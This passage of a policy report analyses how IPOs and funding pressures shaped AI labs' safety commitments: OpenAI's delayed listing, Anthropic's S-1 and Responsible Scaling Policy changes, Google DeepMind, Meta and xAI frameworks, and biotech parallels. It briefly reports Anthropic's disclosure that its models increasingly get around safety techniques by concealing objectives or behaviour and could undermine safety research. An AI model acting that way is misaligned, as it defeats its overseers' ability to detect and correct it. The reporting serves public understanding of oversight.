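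Slowing revenue growth does not fit the timing of the postponement well. In October OpenAI reportedly still expected its annualised revenue to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts the figure at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. The slowdown could explain Altman's decision only if managers had anticipated it. But other weaknesses were visible by August. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue, OpenAI's losses had widened sharply, and its investors wanted a clearer view of its finances.

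Market conditions are the best-documented alternative explanation for the postponement. They were part of the discussion in June, and markets were still unsettled in September, when the war in Iran was pushing up oil prices. Altman's $1 trillion target was a weaker explanation by then, because OpenAI was asking private investors for a valuation 40% above that. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that some of these investors reduced their allocations, and that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by early November at a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion. A much larger public offering might also have struggled to attract investors.

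There is little evidence that OpenAI wanted Anthropic to list first. Waiting would let OpenAI see how the market valued a frontier lab, but Anthropic might use up investors' money. Friar told staff, "We are running our own race." Whatever caused the delay, Altman had a competitive reason to talk about safety. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) observed in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that the announcement put pressure on Amodei, who was calling for a slowdown while Anthropic prepared its own listing.

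Legal exposure is the hardest explanation to separate from safety, because both come from the same incidents. By September, the Hugging Face breach had led to a Senate investigation, and US lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). A company that sells shares to the public must disclose such risks to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. Altman could have had this legal risk in mind and still been honest in describing the problem as safety.

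The price OpenAI could get and the state of the market first made a delay attractive, and safety probably helped settle the date. The following evidence could show how much each reason mattered.

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Safety | Board papers from August or September that name unfinished safety work as the obstacle |
| Private capital | Cash forecasts that show no need for a listing, and an earlier date if private money runs short |
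| Revenue | Internal forecasts from before 11 September that predict the slowdown |
| Market conditions | Advice from banks to wait for a particular price, and a listing once share prices recover, even if safety work is unfinished |
| Anthropic listing first | Messages about waiting to see how its shares trade |
| Legal exposure | Lawyers' advice to wait until an investigation ends |

Before OpenAI lists, it must make its S-1 public, including the confidential drafts. Those drafts could show how its description of safety and legal risks changed after June. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the company to be ready to list in 2027. EconoTimes reports that it is aiming for the first half of that year.

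OpenAI can probably afford to wait longer. Forlini reports that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, and Huxiu reports that it expects to burn through $40 billion of cash in 2027. If most of the $130 billion is available to spend, it would last more than three years at that rate. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would list when both the business and society were ready, but he set no test for society's readiness. If OpenAI lists in the spring, outsiders will have no agreed way to tell whether it has finished the safety work he cited or just got a better price.

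## Anthropic's stock market listing, October and November 2026

Anthropic went public while OpenAI waited. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It published the document on 26 October, amended it three times in November, and began trading on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion and a separate private sale raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

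The listing also gave Anthropic's statements about safety more legal weight. The board can rewrite the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) at any time, but people who buy the shares can sue over a false statement in the S-1.

### Liability for false statements

People who buy newly registered shares can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect, or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors do not have to prove that the company lied or was careless. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly.

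Damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offer price. Suppose Anthropic had hidden a serious safety failure, and news of it left the shares 10% below the offer price. Investors who bought in the offering could claim about $8.1 billion in total, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had another cause. By comparison, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

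Section 11 concerns whether a statement was accurate, not how the company behaves later. Suppose Anthropic had gone public in 2025 and included its old pause rule in the S-1. Dropping the rule in February 2026 would not by itself have made the filing false, because managers may have meant it at the time. But Holden Karnofsky was already pushing for a change in 2025, and investors could have asked why Anthropic didn't disclose that. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion can mislead if a company omits facts about the basis for that opinion.

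Warnings carry less legal risk than promises. Courts usually reject claims that a forecast was misleading if the company put specific warnings next to it. A 1995 law gives companies broader protection for forecasts, but it excludes IPOs, so a company going public depends heavily on its warnings. Its lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of and little reason to let it promise restraint.

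In a 2023 case against Facebook, a federal appeals court held that a company may mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. Anthropic corrected a warning of this kind during its listing, as Zinner (2026) shows in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* by comparing successive versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. Nobody has said why Anthropic made the change, but a careful securities lawyer would have asked for it.

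Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points to a legal risk of such candour. Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". After an accident, for example, victims could cite them as evidence that the company had foreseen the danger. Anthropic therefore has legal reasons both to warn investors about every kind of harm and to keep the details general.

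### What Anthropic told investors

In its filing, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern. An Anthropic researcher had resigned and publicly criticized the company in September, so it would have been hard to defend attributing the concern only to outsiders.

Anthropic's most informative warnings describe things that have already happened. According to Nolan, the company disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. It added that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". The models also do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Anthropic doubts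 that any single insurer, or possibly even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident.

Anthropic also told investors that its safety positions could lose it business, and gave the Pentagon dispute as the main example. Mowshowitz still thinks the filing understates both the danger and how much Anthropic is willing to give up to reduce it. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly. The filing's "could" is mild compared with the 10% to 25% chance that Amodei has elsewhere given of AI destroying humanity.

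Mowshowitz reads the filing's position on slowing down as a commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and to do little else unless the whole industry takes part. He also finds that Anthropic's business plan centers on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic therefore tells investors that this work is both a source of danger and necessary for its success.

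Amodei went further on the day trading began. According to NPR, he promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He also said Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, and he did not make the promise depend on competitors. But he made it at the stock exchange, not in the registration statement, so Section 11 does not apply. Investors could sue under the rule against fraud in share trading, but they would have to prove that he knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Soon afterwards, Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks, which is some evidence that he meant it.

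### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says that because Twitter was an ordinary company, its directors could not have refused Elon Musk's very high offer just because they distrusted him. He says a public benefit corporation's directors could weigh such concerns.

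The duty is hard to enforce. Delaware law protects a board's decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not act irrationally. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The listing therefore made a lawsuit much easier to bring, since $2 million bought about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. But investors can use this right whether they think Anthropic spends too much on safety or too little.

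The Long-Term Benefit Trust gives Anthropic's public purpose some internal protection. It elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. Four of the Trust's five seats are filled. The trustees have backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics, and include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Trust does not approve each model release, so its main power over releases is to choose the directors.

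The founders hold most of the remaining power through a single share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
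| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything, including the three directors the Trust does not elect | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The founders keep their majority even if they give away nearly all their other shares, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. They could lose control in two ways. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's, so public investors would decide. The share also disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust would still choose most of the board, but public shareholders would gain real power over everything else.

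Class N shares generally become ordinary voting stock only if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. This prevents a large supplier from using its stake to influence a shareholder vote.

The founders may also have a way around the Trust. NPR reports that it can be dissolved with the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder could therefore block this. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, worries that in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. The trust agreement was not public when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the arrangement in October, so outsiders could not check the exact terms.

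### The pressure that remains

Public investors cannot replace Anthropic's directors or force a sale while the founders hold their majority. Investors have grown used to such terms. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's figures, which show that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Investors who dislike a decision can still sell their shares, and a falling share price affects people who have power over safety.

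Employees are the most exposed to changes in the share price. Their combined equity is worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR, so a 10% fall would cost them about $23 billion on paper. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, which left at least 90% tied to the share price. Each founder holds more than $20 billion of stock, although the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

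This affects one of the policy's main internal checks. Anthropic must share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much. These employees now have a strong personal interest in news that keeps the share price high. Wealth could also make them more independent, since someone with several million dollars can afford to resign. There is no evidence yet of which effect is stronger.

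Staff with close ties to the AI safety movement might once have lost friends and reputation by going along with a broken promise. That risk may be shrinking. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the movement that helped create it.

A low share price would also make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money again. During a pause, the company would still have to pay its computing suppliers, regardless of its share price or the founders' voting majority.

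### Changes to the safety policy during the listing

Anthropic revised the RSP four times between February's rewrite and the listing. The changes did not consistently strengthen or weaken the policy as the listing approached.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on safety commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | RSP 3.1 redefines the AI research threshold and notes that Anthropic may pause in cases the policy does not list | Mostly clarifies |
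| 29 April | RSP 3.2 lets the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers | Strengthens |
| 26 May | RSP 3.3 rewrites the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| 1 June | Anthropic announces its confidential draft S-1 | None |
| 8 July | RSP 3.4 makes the AI research threshold harder to meet and changes the rules on redactions | Mostly weakens |
| August | Anthropic publishes a risk report, with redactions | Carries out a commitment |
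| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its S-1 | Adds liability for its risk statements |
| 5 November | METR publishes two assessments of Anthropic's AI research | Adds an outside check |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors it has met the AI research threshold | Could trigger stricter duties |

Version 3.2 strengthened the Trust by letting it ask for an outside review of a risk report even when the policy would not otherwise require one, although the review may stay private.

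The weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) covered models that could significantly help a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the threshold has also covered weapons only as destructive as COVID-19, but a model now meets it only if it could replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

With version 3.4, Anthropic stopped promising to share unredacted risk reports with all regular staff. It now promises them to at least 200 people, less than 4% of its roughly 5,300 employees, though the rest still receive versions with few redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It also agreed to mark every redaction in the public version and to try to justify each one briefly.

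### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The most important change in version 3.4 concerned the threshold for automated AI research, which determines which models count as "highly capable". The threshold therefore also determines when an outsider must review a heavily redacted report and when Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay a model can apply.

Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In version 3.1, Anthropic compared the pace of progress only with what it would expect without significant help from AI. In version 3.4, the pace must also be twice the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models.

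Suppose, for example, that progress would have slowed to 6 units a year without AI's help, the fastest earlier pace was 10, and the current pace is 13. Anthropic would have met the threshold under version 3.1, because 13 is more than twice 6. Under version 3.4, progress would have to reach 20 units a year, twice the fastest earlier pace.

Anthropic gave a coherent reason for the change. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and if AI help only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same rate. But Anthropic adopted the harder test when it was already close to the threshold. In its August risk report, it estimated that AI progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. METR had access to the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner. METR thought the public version understated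 the acceleration. It also thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

The change also came five weeks after Anthropic announced its confidential draft S-1, but the evidence for a link is weak. Investors may well have welcomed news that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because faster research is central to its business plan. How close Anthropic was to the threshold explains the timing more directly, and the company still declared the threshold met four months later, despite the harder test.

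In its first public S-1, Anthropic stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help probably accounted for most of the speed-up. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold.

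Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself, and the two statements can both be true. There is also a good safety reason to act on forecasts, because by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened.

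Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The RSP requires a risk report only every three to six months, so the public might otherwise have waited longer for the news. Anthropic had a strong legal reason to disclose the decision before it sold any shares, because a reasonable investor would want to know that AI was about to double the speed of the company's progress. METR's findings may also have prompted the disclosure, and Anthropic had already promised to publish more on the subject. Even so, this is the clearest sign that a listing can improve what a lab tells the public about safety.

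The disclosure still left out the evidence readers would need to check it. Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it withheld the information because releasing it could speed up other developers, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. As a result, outsiders have to rely largely on trust when judging a decision based on forecasts.

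The news did not visibly put investors off. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most about $64 billion before any extra shares for the banks. In the end, the company raised $81.3 billion. By Spence's test, investors can learn little from warnings like these about how careful a lab is, because even a careless lab could publish them without giving up much.

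### Do the warnings bind anyone?

Chakravorti objects that the filing covers the harm AI could do to Anthropic's shareholders but not to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would explain, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Delaware law already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, but he finds that Anthropic describes its efforts and not the results.

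The warnings also don't stop Anthropic from taking the risks they describe. It can tell investors that its models might escape its control and then train a more capable one. If that happens, shareholders will have a weaker claim because Anthropic told them about the risk, but people outside the company will not have agreed to it. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly.

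A reasonable reply to these critics is that the listing makes it riskier for Anthropic to mislead the public. While Anthropic was private, the public could read its risk reports but had little power to punish a misleading one. Now a false statement in the S-1 could cost the company billions of dollars. The founders can also ignore shareholders who want a faster release, which few managers of listed companies can do without risk to themselves.

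The reply is a stronger argument that Anthropic will be honest than that it will show restraint. The founders who control the votes also led the company when it dropped its pause commitment, so their control protects their freedom to use their own judgement but doesn't ensure that they will keep any particular promise. OpenAI's agreement with California goes further on one point, because it requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety. Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests even in those decisions.

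Anthropic's next risk report, due by February 2027, will show how much the November decision binds the company. If the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that outsiders need, a reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must read the full version and publish an assessment. But Anthropic based its decision on future models, so it could still conclude that none of its current models is highly capable, in which case the policy would not require a review.

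## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: comparison cases

If labs weaken their safety promises because of funding rounds, Google DeepMind and Meta should have kept theirs longer than Anthropic and OpenAI did, because Alphabet and Meta have paid for their models mainly out of advertising profits. xAI is a different comparison because it raised tens of billions of dollars while promising very little.

### How independent the parent companies are

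The contrast has faded since the end of 2025. Until then, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, brought in tens of billions of dollars a year more than they spent. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* that the building boom had pushed both companies into negative free cash flow, meaning that they now spend more on running and expanding their businesses than those businesses bring in. They have to cover the difference from savings or by raising money. Fortune reported in October that Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for 2026, and Meta up to $145 billion.

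Google and Meta have always had investors, although their founders hold enough votes to overrule the public shareholders. Google also owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing capacity, so it gains when investors are willing to fund this rival. The changes that Google DeepMind and Meta made in 2025 are therefore better evidence than those they made in 2026.

### Google DeepMind's four versions

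Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. The policy centred on critical capability levels, the thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), if a model neared a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further development or release, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. It had to ensure that no model reached a threshold without suitable security, and that it released no such model without suitable safeguards. This was weaker than Anthropic's pause commitment at the time, but it still committed the company to those outcomes.

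The commitment lasted less than nine months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) said only that the company's response "may involve" putting development or release on hold, and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) omitted that sentence. Each revision, including the latest, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), also strengthened part of the framework.

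| Version | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Recommends a security level for each misuse threshold; adds the risk that a model deceives its overseers | Makes a pause optional; drops target intervals for testing; drops the threshold for helping experts create new biological weapons |
| 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation; requires a safety review before large internal uses of models that speed up AI research | Drops the mention of a pause; lets weak safeguards on rivals' models count in favour of a release; stops naming the councils that approve responses |
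| 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Adds lower warning levels for weapons and loss of control; recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups | Adds a second condition before an updated model needs a full reassessment; allows some small releases without one |

Google DeepMind can still block a dangerous model under version 3.1. An internal body must accept the remaining risk before a release, and the company can develop a model above a threshold further only if it considers its security adequate, though matching its rivals' security can still be enough. But the company no longer describes what it would do if the safeguards weren't ready, which is the situation a pause commitment is meant to cover.

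Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is, on balance, better than version 3.0. In version 3.0, the company called its approach to misaligned models "illustrative only". It now promises regular risk assessments once a model might be able to get around basic oversight. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the new version is an improvement but finds it thin on governance. The new governance section mentions "escalation procedures" without explaining who can stop a release.

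*Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) confirmed that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September.

Google DeepMind had no funding rounds, and these dates fit summits and laws better. The company published version 2.0 days before the Paris summit, which was the deadline set in Seoul. It published version 3.0 several weeks after the EU's duties for general-purpose AI took effect, and added manipulation, a risk the EU's Code of Practice also covers. Those events account for the additions but not for the loss of the pause, since neither the summit nor the Code required the company to drop it.

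Competition is a more likely reason for that loss. In every version of its framework since 2.0, Google DeepMind has argued that its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its own pause commitment in February 2026. Google DeepMind had made its pause optional a year earlier and removed it five months before Anthropic's change, while its parent company was still generating plenty of cash. This is the strongest evidence in any of the cases that a lab may weaken a pause promise even when it doesn't need new investors.

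### The dispute over Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, then in force, required Google DeepMind to carry out a new risk assessment if an updated model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published one.

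A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said it had also run further safety tests, which showed that Deep Think was safe to release. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google referred questioners to tests of the older one.

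Google has not confirmed the inference, and it may have followed its own rule even if the inference is right. The framework required an assessment but didn't require Google to publish it, and the additional evaluations could have been that assessment. Outsiders can't tell, because Google didn't explain what the evaluations covered. Google was more open six months earlier, when it published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for the previous version of the same mode.

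Two months after the dispute, Google DeepMind narrowed the rule. Under version 3.1, a jump in performance requires a full assessment only if the company also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This is sensible in principle, since a model can get much better at puzzles without becoming more useful to someone building a weapon. But it makes the rule harder for outsiders to check, because a jump on a public benchmark is visible to everyone and Google's judgment about the risk is not. The change log doesn't mention the new condition, listing only "more detail on our risk management process", which Rijo counts among the editorial changes.

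Google has also held a model back. At the end of September 2026, it released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to vetted cybersecurity experts at first to prevent misuse by hackers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. This time it published a long account of its tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and includes testing by outsiders. Google gave up some early revenue in a year when its spending exceeded its income, so tighter finances did not stop it from being cautious. OpenAI had announced similar limits on Astra's hacking abilities a month earlier, which reduced what Google stood to lose by being cautious.

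### Meta's rewrite

Meta published its first framework in February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* committed the company to stop developing a model if it could uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" narrowed this promise, because a model that only matched what others already offered would not trigger it. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

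On 8 April 2026 Meta replaced its earlier framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new policy "significantly updated and more rigorous". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* adds loss of control, a gap in the first version, to the risks it covers. Outside reviewers credited Meta with describing the risks in more detail but also counted it among the companies that had weakened or abandoned a promise to pause.

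Meta published the revised framework in 2026, together with a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark. The product launch explains the date better than a need for money does. But Meta's spending was rising towards $145 billion at the time, so the revision is weaker evidence than Google DeepMind's changes of how a lab behaves without financial pressure.

### xAI raises money without strong promises

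Elon Musk's xAI has been financed both independently and as part of another company. It raised $6 billion in December 2024, $10 billion in debt and equity in July 2025, and $20 billion in January 2026. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June.

xAI's safety promises were thin throughout. The draft framework of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, and the full version came out in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. It did contain one unusually clear rule, which barred xAI from releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. This test measures whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true when pressured to lie.

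A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, and a test of honesty in conversation may reveal little about such a model. But the limit was meant to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, and Gallagher argues that this risk is probably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit.

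The rule was easy to check, so outsiders could see that xAI had released a model above the limit. But the rule was not credible, because xAI lost little by ignoring it. The company's next funding round, four months later, was its largest.

None of the financing explanations fits the order of events well. xAI had only a draft framework when it raised money in July 2025, so it did not need a strong promise to attract investors. It strengthened the framework after raising the money, the opposite of what time inconsistency would predict. There is no sign that investors asked for the coding exception. Perhaps they were backing Musk and paid little attention to safety policy, in which case xAI had no financial reason to write a strict framework or to abandon one.

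### Scores across companies

Two studies have each used one method to compare several companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find flaws. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

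OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI and Anthropic depended on outside investors, while the other four were among the most profitable companies in the world. Apple was also among the most profitable, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

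A rough count by financing shows little difference in how companies scored on protecting model weights. Seven of the ten companies listed on a stock exchange scored zero, as did four of the six private ones. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. Some of the companies also hardly develop models. The study measured disclosure at a single moment, so it can't show whether any company weakened a promise, and xAI was not among the signatories.

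The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more recent and covers safety frameworks directly. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. These are the results for the five American labs, with the change since the previous edition in December 2025.

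| Company | Main source of money | Overall score | Change in grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investors | 2.66 (C+) | None | B- |
| OpenAI | Outside investors | 2.28 (C) | Down from C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company | 2.01 (C) | None | C |
| Meta | Parent company | 1.32 (D+) | Up from D | C- |
| xAI | Outside investors, then SpaceX | 0.65 (F) | Down from D | D |

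The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. xAI is not on that list, but it had made little commitment to pause in the first place. The reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. This could make all the grades harsher. This possible bias matters less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check for Google DeepMind by reading its four frameworks in order. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered its score.

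### Do the scores differ by type of financing?

Anthropic and OpenAI score above Google DeepMind and Meta, both overall and on their frameworks. If outside investors made labs less careful, they should score lower. Their higher scores don't show that raising money makes a lab safer. People worried about AI risk founded both labs, and that probably affected their policies more than the source of their money did. A company can also score well while getting worse, as Anthropic did after dropping its pause commitment.

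The averages depend heavily on how xAI is classified. Counting xAI as a lab funded by outside investors lowers that group's average to 1.86, only 0.2 points above the average for Google DeepMind and Meta. But SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, so one could equally count it as funded by a parent company, which widens the gap to 1.1 points.

Changes over time give the financing claim a little more support. Between December 2025 and July 2026, two of the five labs' grades fell, and both labs had raised outside money in those months. But Anthropic also raised outside money, and its grade held steady. If the two falls had been random, there would have been a 30% chance that both were among the three labs that raised money.

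Five companies would be too few to settle the question even if all three investor-funded labs had scored below both of the others. There are ten ways to choose three labs out of five, so that result would have a one in ten chance of happening by luck, which is higher than the usual statistical standard of one in twenty.

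## Biotech companies: financing pressure and disclosure

Biotech companies offer a much larger sample than five frontier AI labs, and many have faced a similar financial problem. They spend for years before earning anything, raise money in stages, and know more about their products' risks than investors do. Researchers have compared hundreds of their drugs and contracts, and regulators have sometimes revealed what a company knew when it asked investors for money.

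A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials before a company asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve it. Phase I mainly tests safety, usually on fewer than 30 people. Phase II also tests whether the drug works, on up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III may involve thousands. In one sample of drugs from large companies, the average cost rose from $15 million for Phase I to $24 million for Phase II and $86 million for Phase III, in 2000 dollars. A small company therefore has to decide several times whether to continue, and often has to raise more money to do so.

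### Giving up control when money is scarce

A small biotech company can pay for research by selling shares or by forming an alliance with a large drug company. The alliance contract divides control over the project between the two companies. *The Control of Strategic Alliances* (Merges and Lerner, 1997) examined 200 such contracts and found that small companies kept more control when their finances were healthier.

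Small biotech companies seem to rely more on alliances when the stock market is less willing to fund them, according to *Do equity financing cycles matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003), a study of 200 agreements from 1980 to 1995. An earlier version (Lerner and Tsai, 2000) found that agreements signed when funding was scarce were significantly less successful than the rest if they gave the large partner most of the control. The partners were also unusually likely to renegotiate these agreements once funding improved. *The Business of Biotechnology* describes alliances formed when funding was scarce as less likely to lead to an approved drug.

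The study tests a theory by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that a project may go better if the small company controls it, but that a company short of cash may be unable to insist on control. Some of the failures may have happened because the companies that accepted bad terms were the ones with weak drugs. But the renegotiations suggest that bargaining power mattered too, because a rising stock market gives a small company other ways to raise money without improving a weak drug.

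These studies support the claim that financing can change who controls a company's decisions. They apply less well to OpenAI's restructuring, because OpenAI accepted its investors' conditions when money for AI was plentiful. They also don't measure safety, and a large drug company that gains control of a project might run its trials more carefully than the smaller company would have.

### Continuing with weak drugs

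The closest thing in biotech to a lab's pause is a decision to stop developing a drug. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, explain why a small company may decide against it. Suppose a drug has a probability p of succeeding in Phase II and would then be worth X. The trial costs I, and the company could get A for the drug by giving up now. Shareholders gain from the trial if

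pX − I ≥ A

A manager whose company has only one drug may lose a job, or years of specialised knowledge, if the drug is dropped. If continuing has a private benefit b for that manager, the company will go ahead whenever

pX − I + b ≥ A

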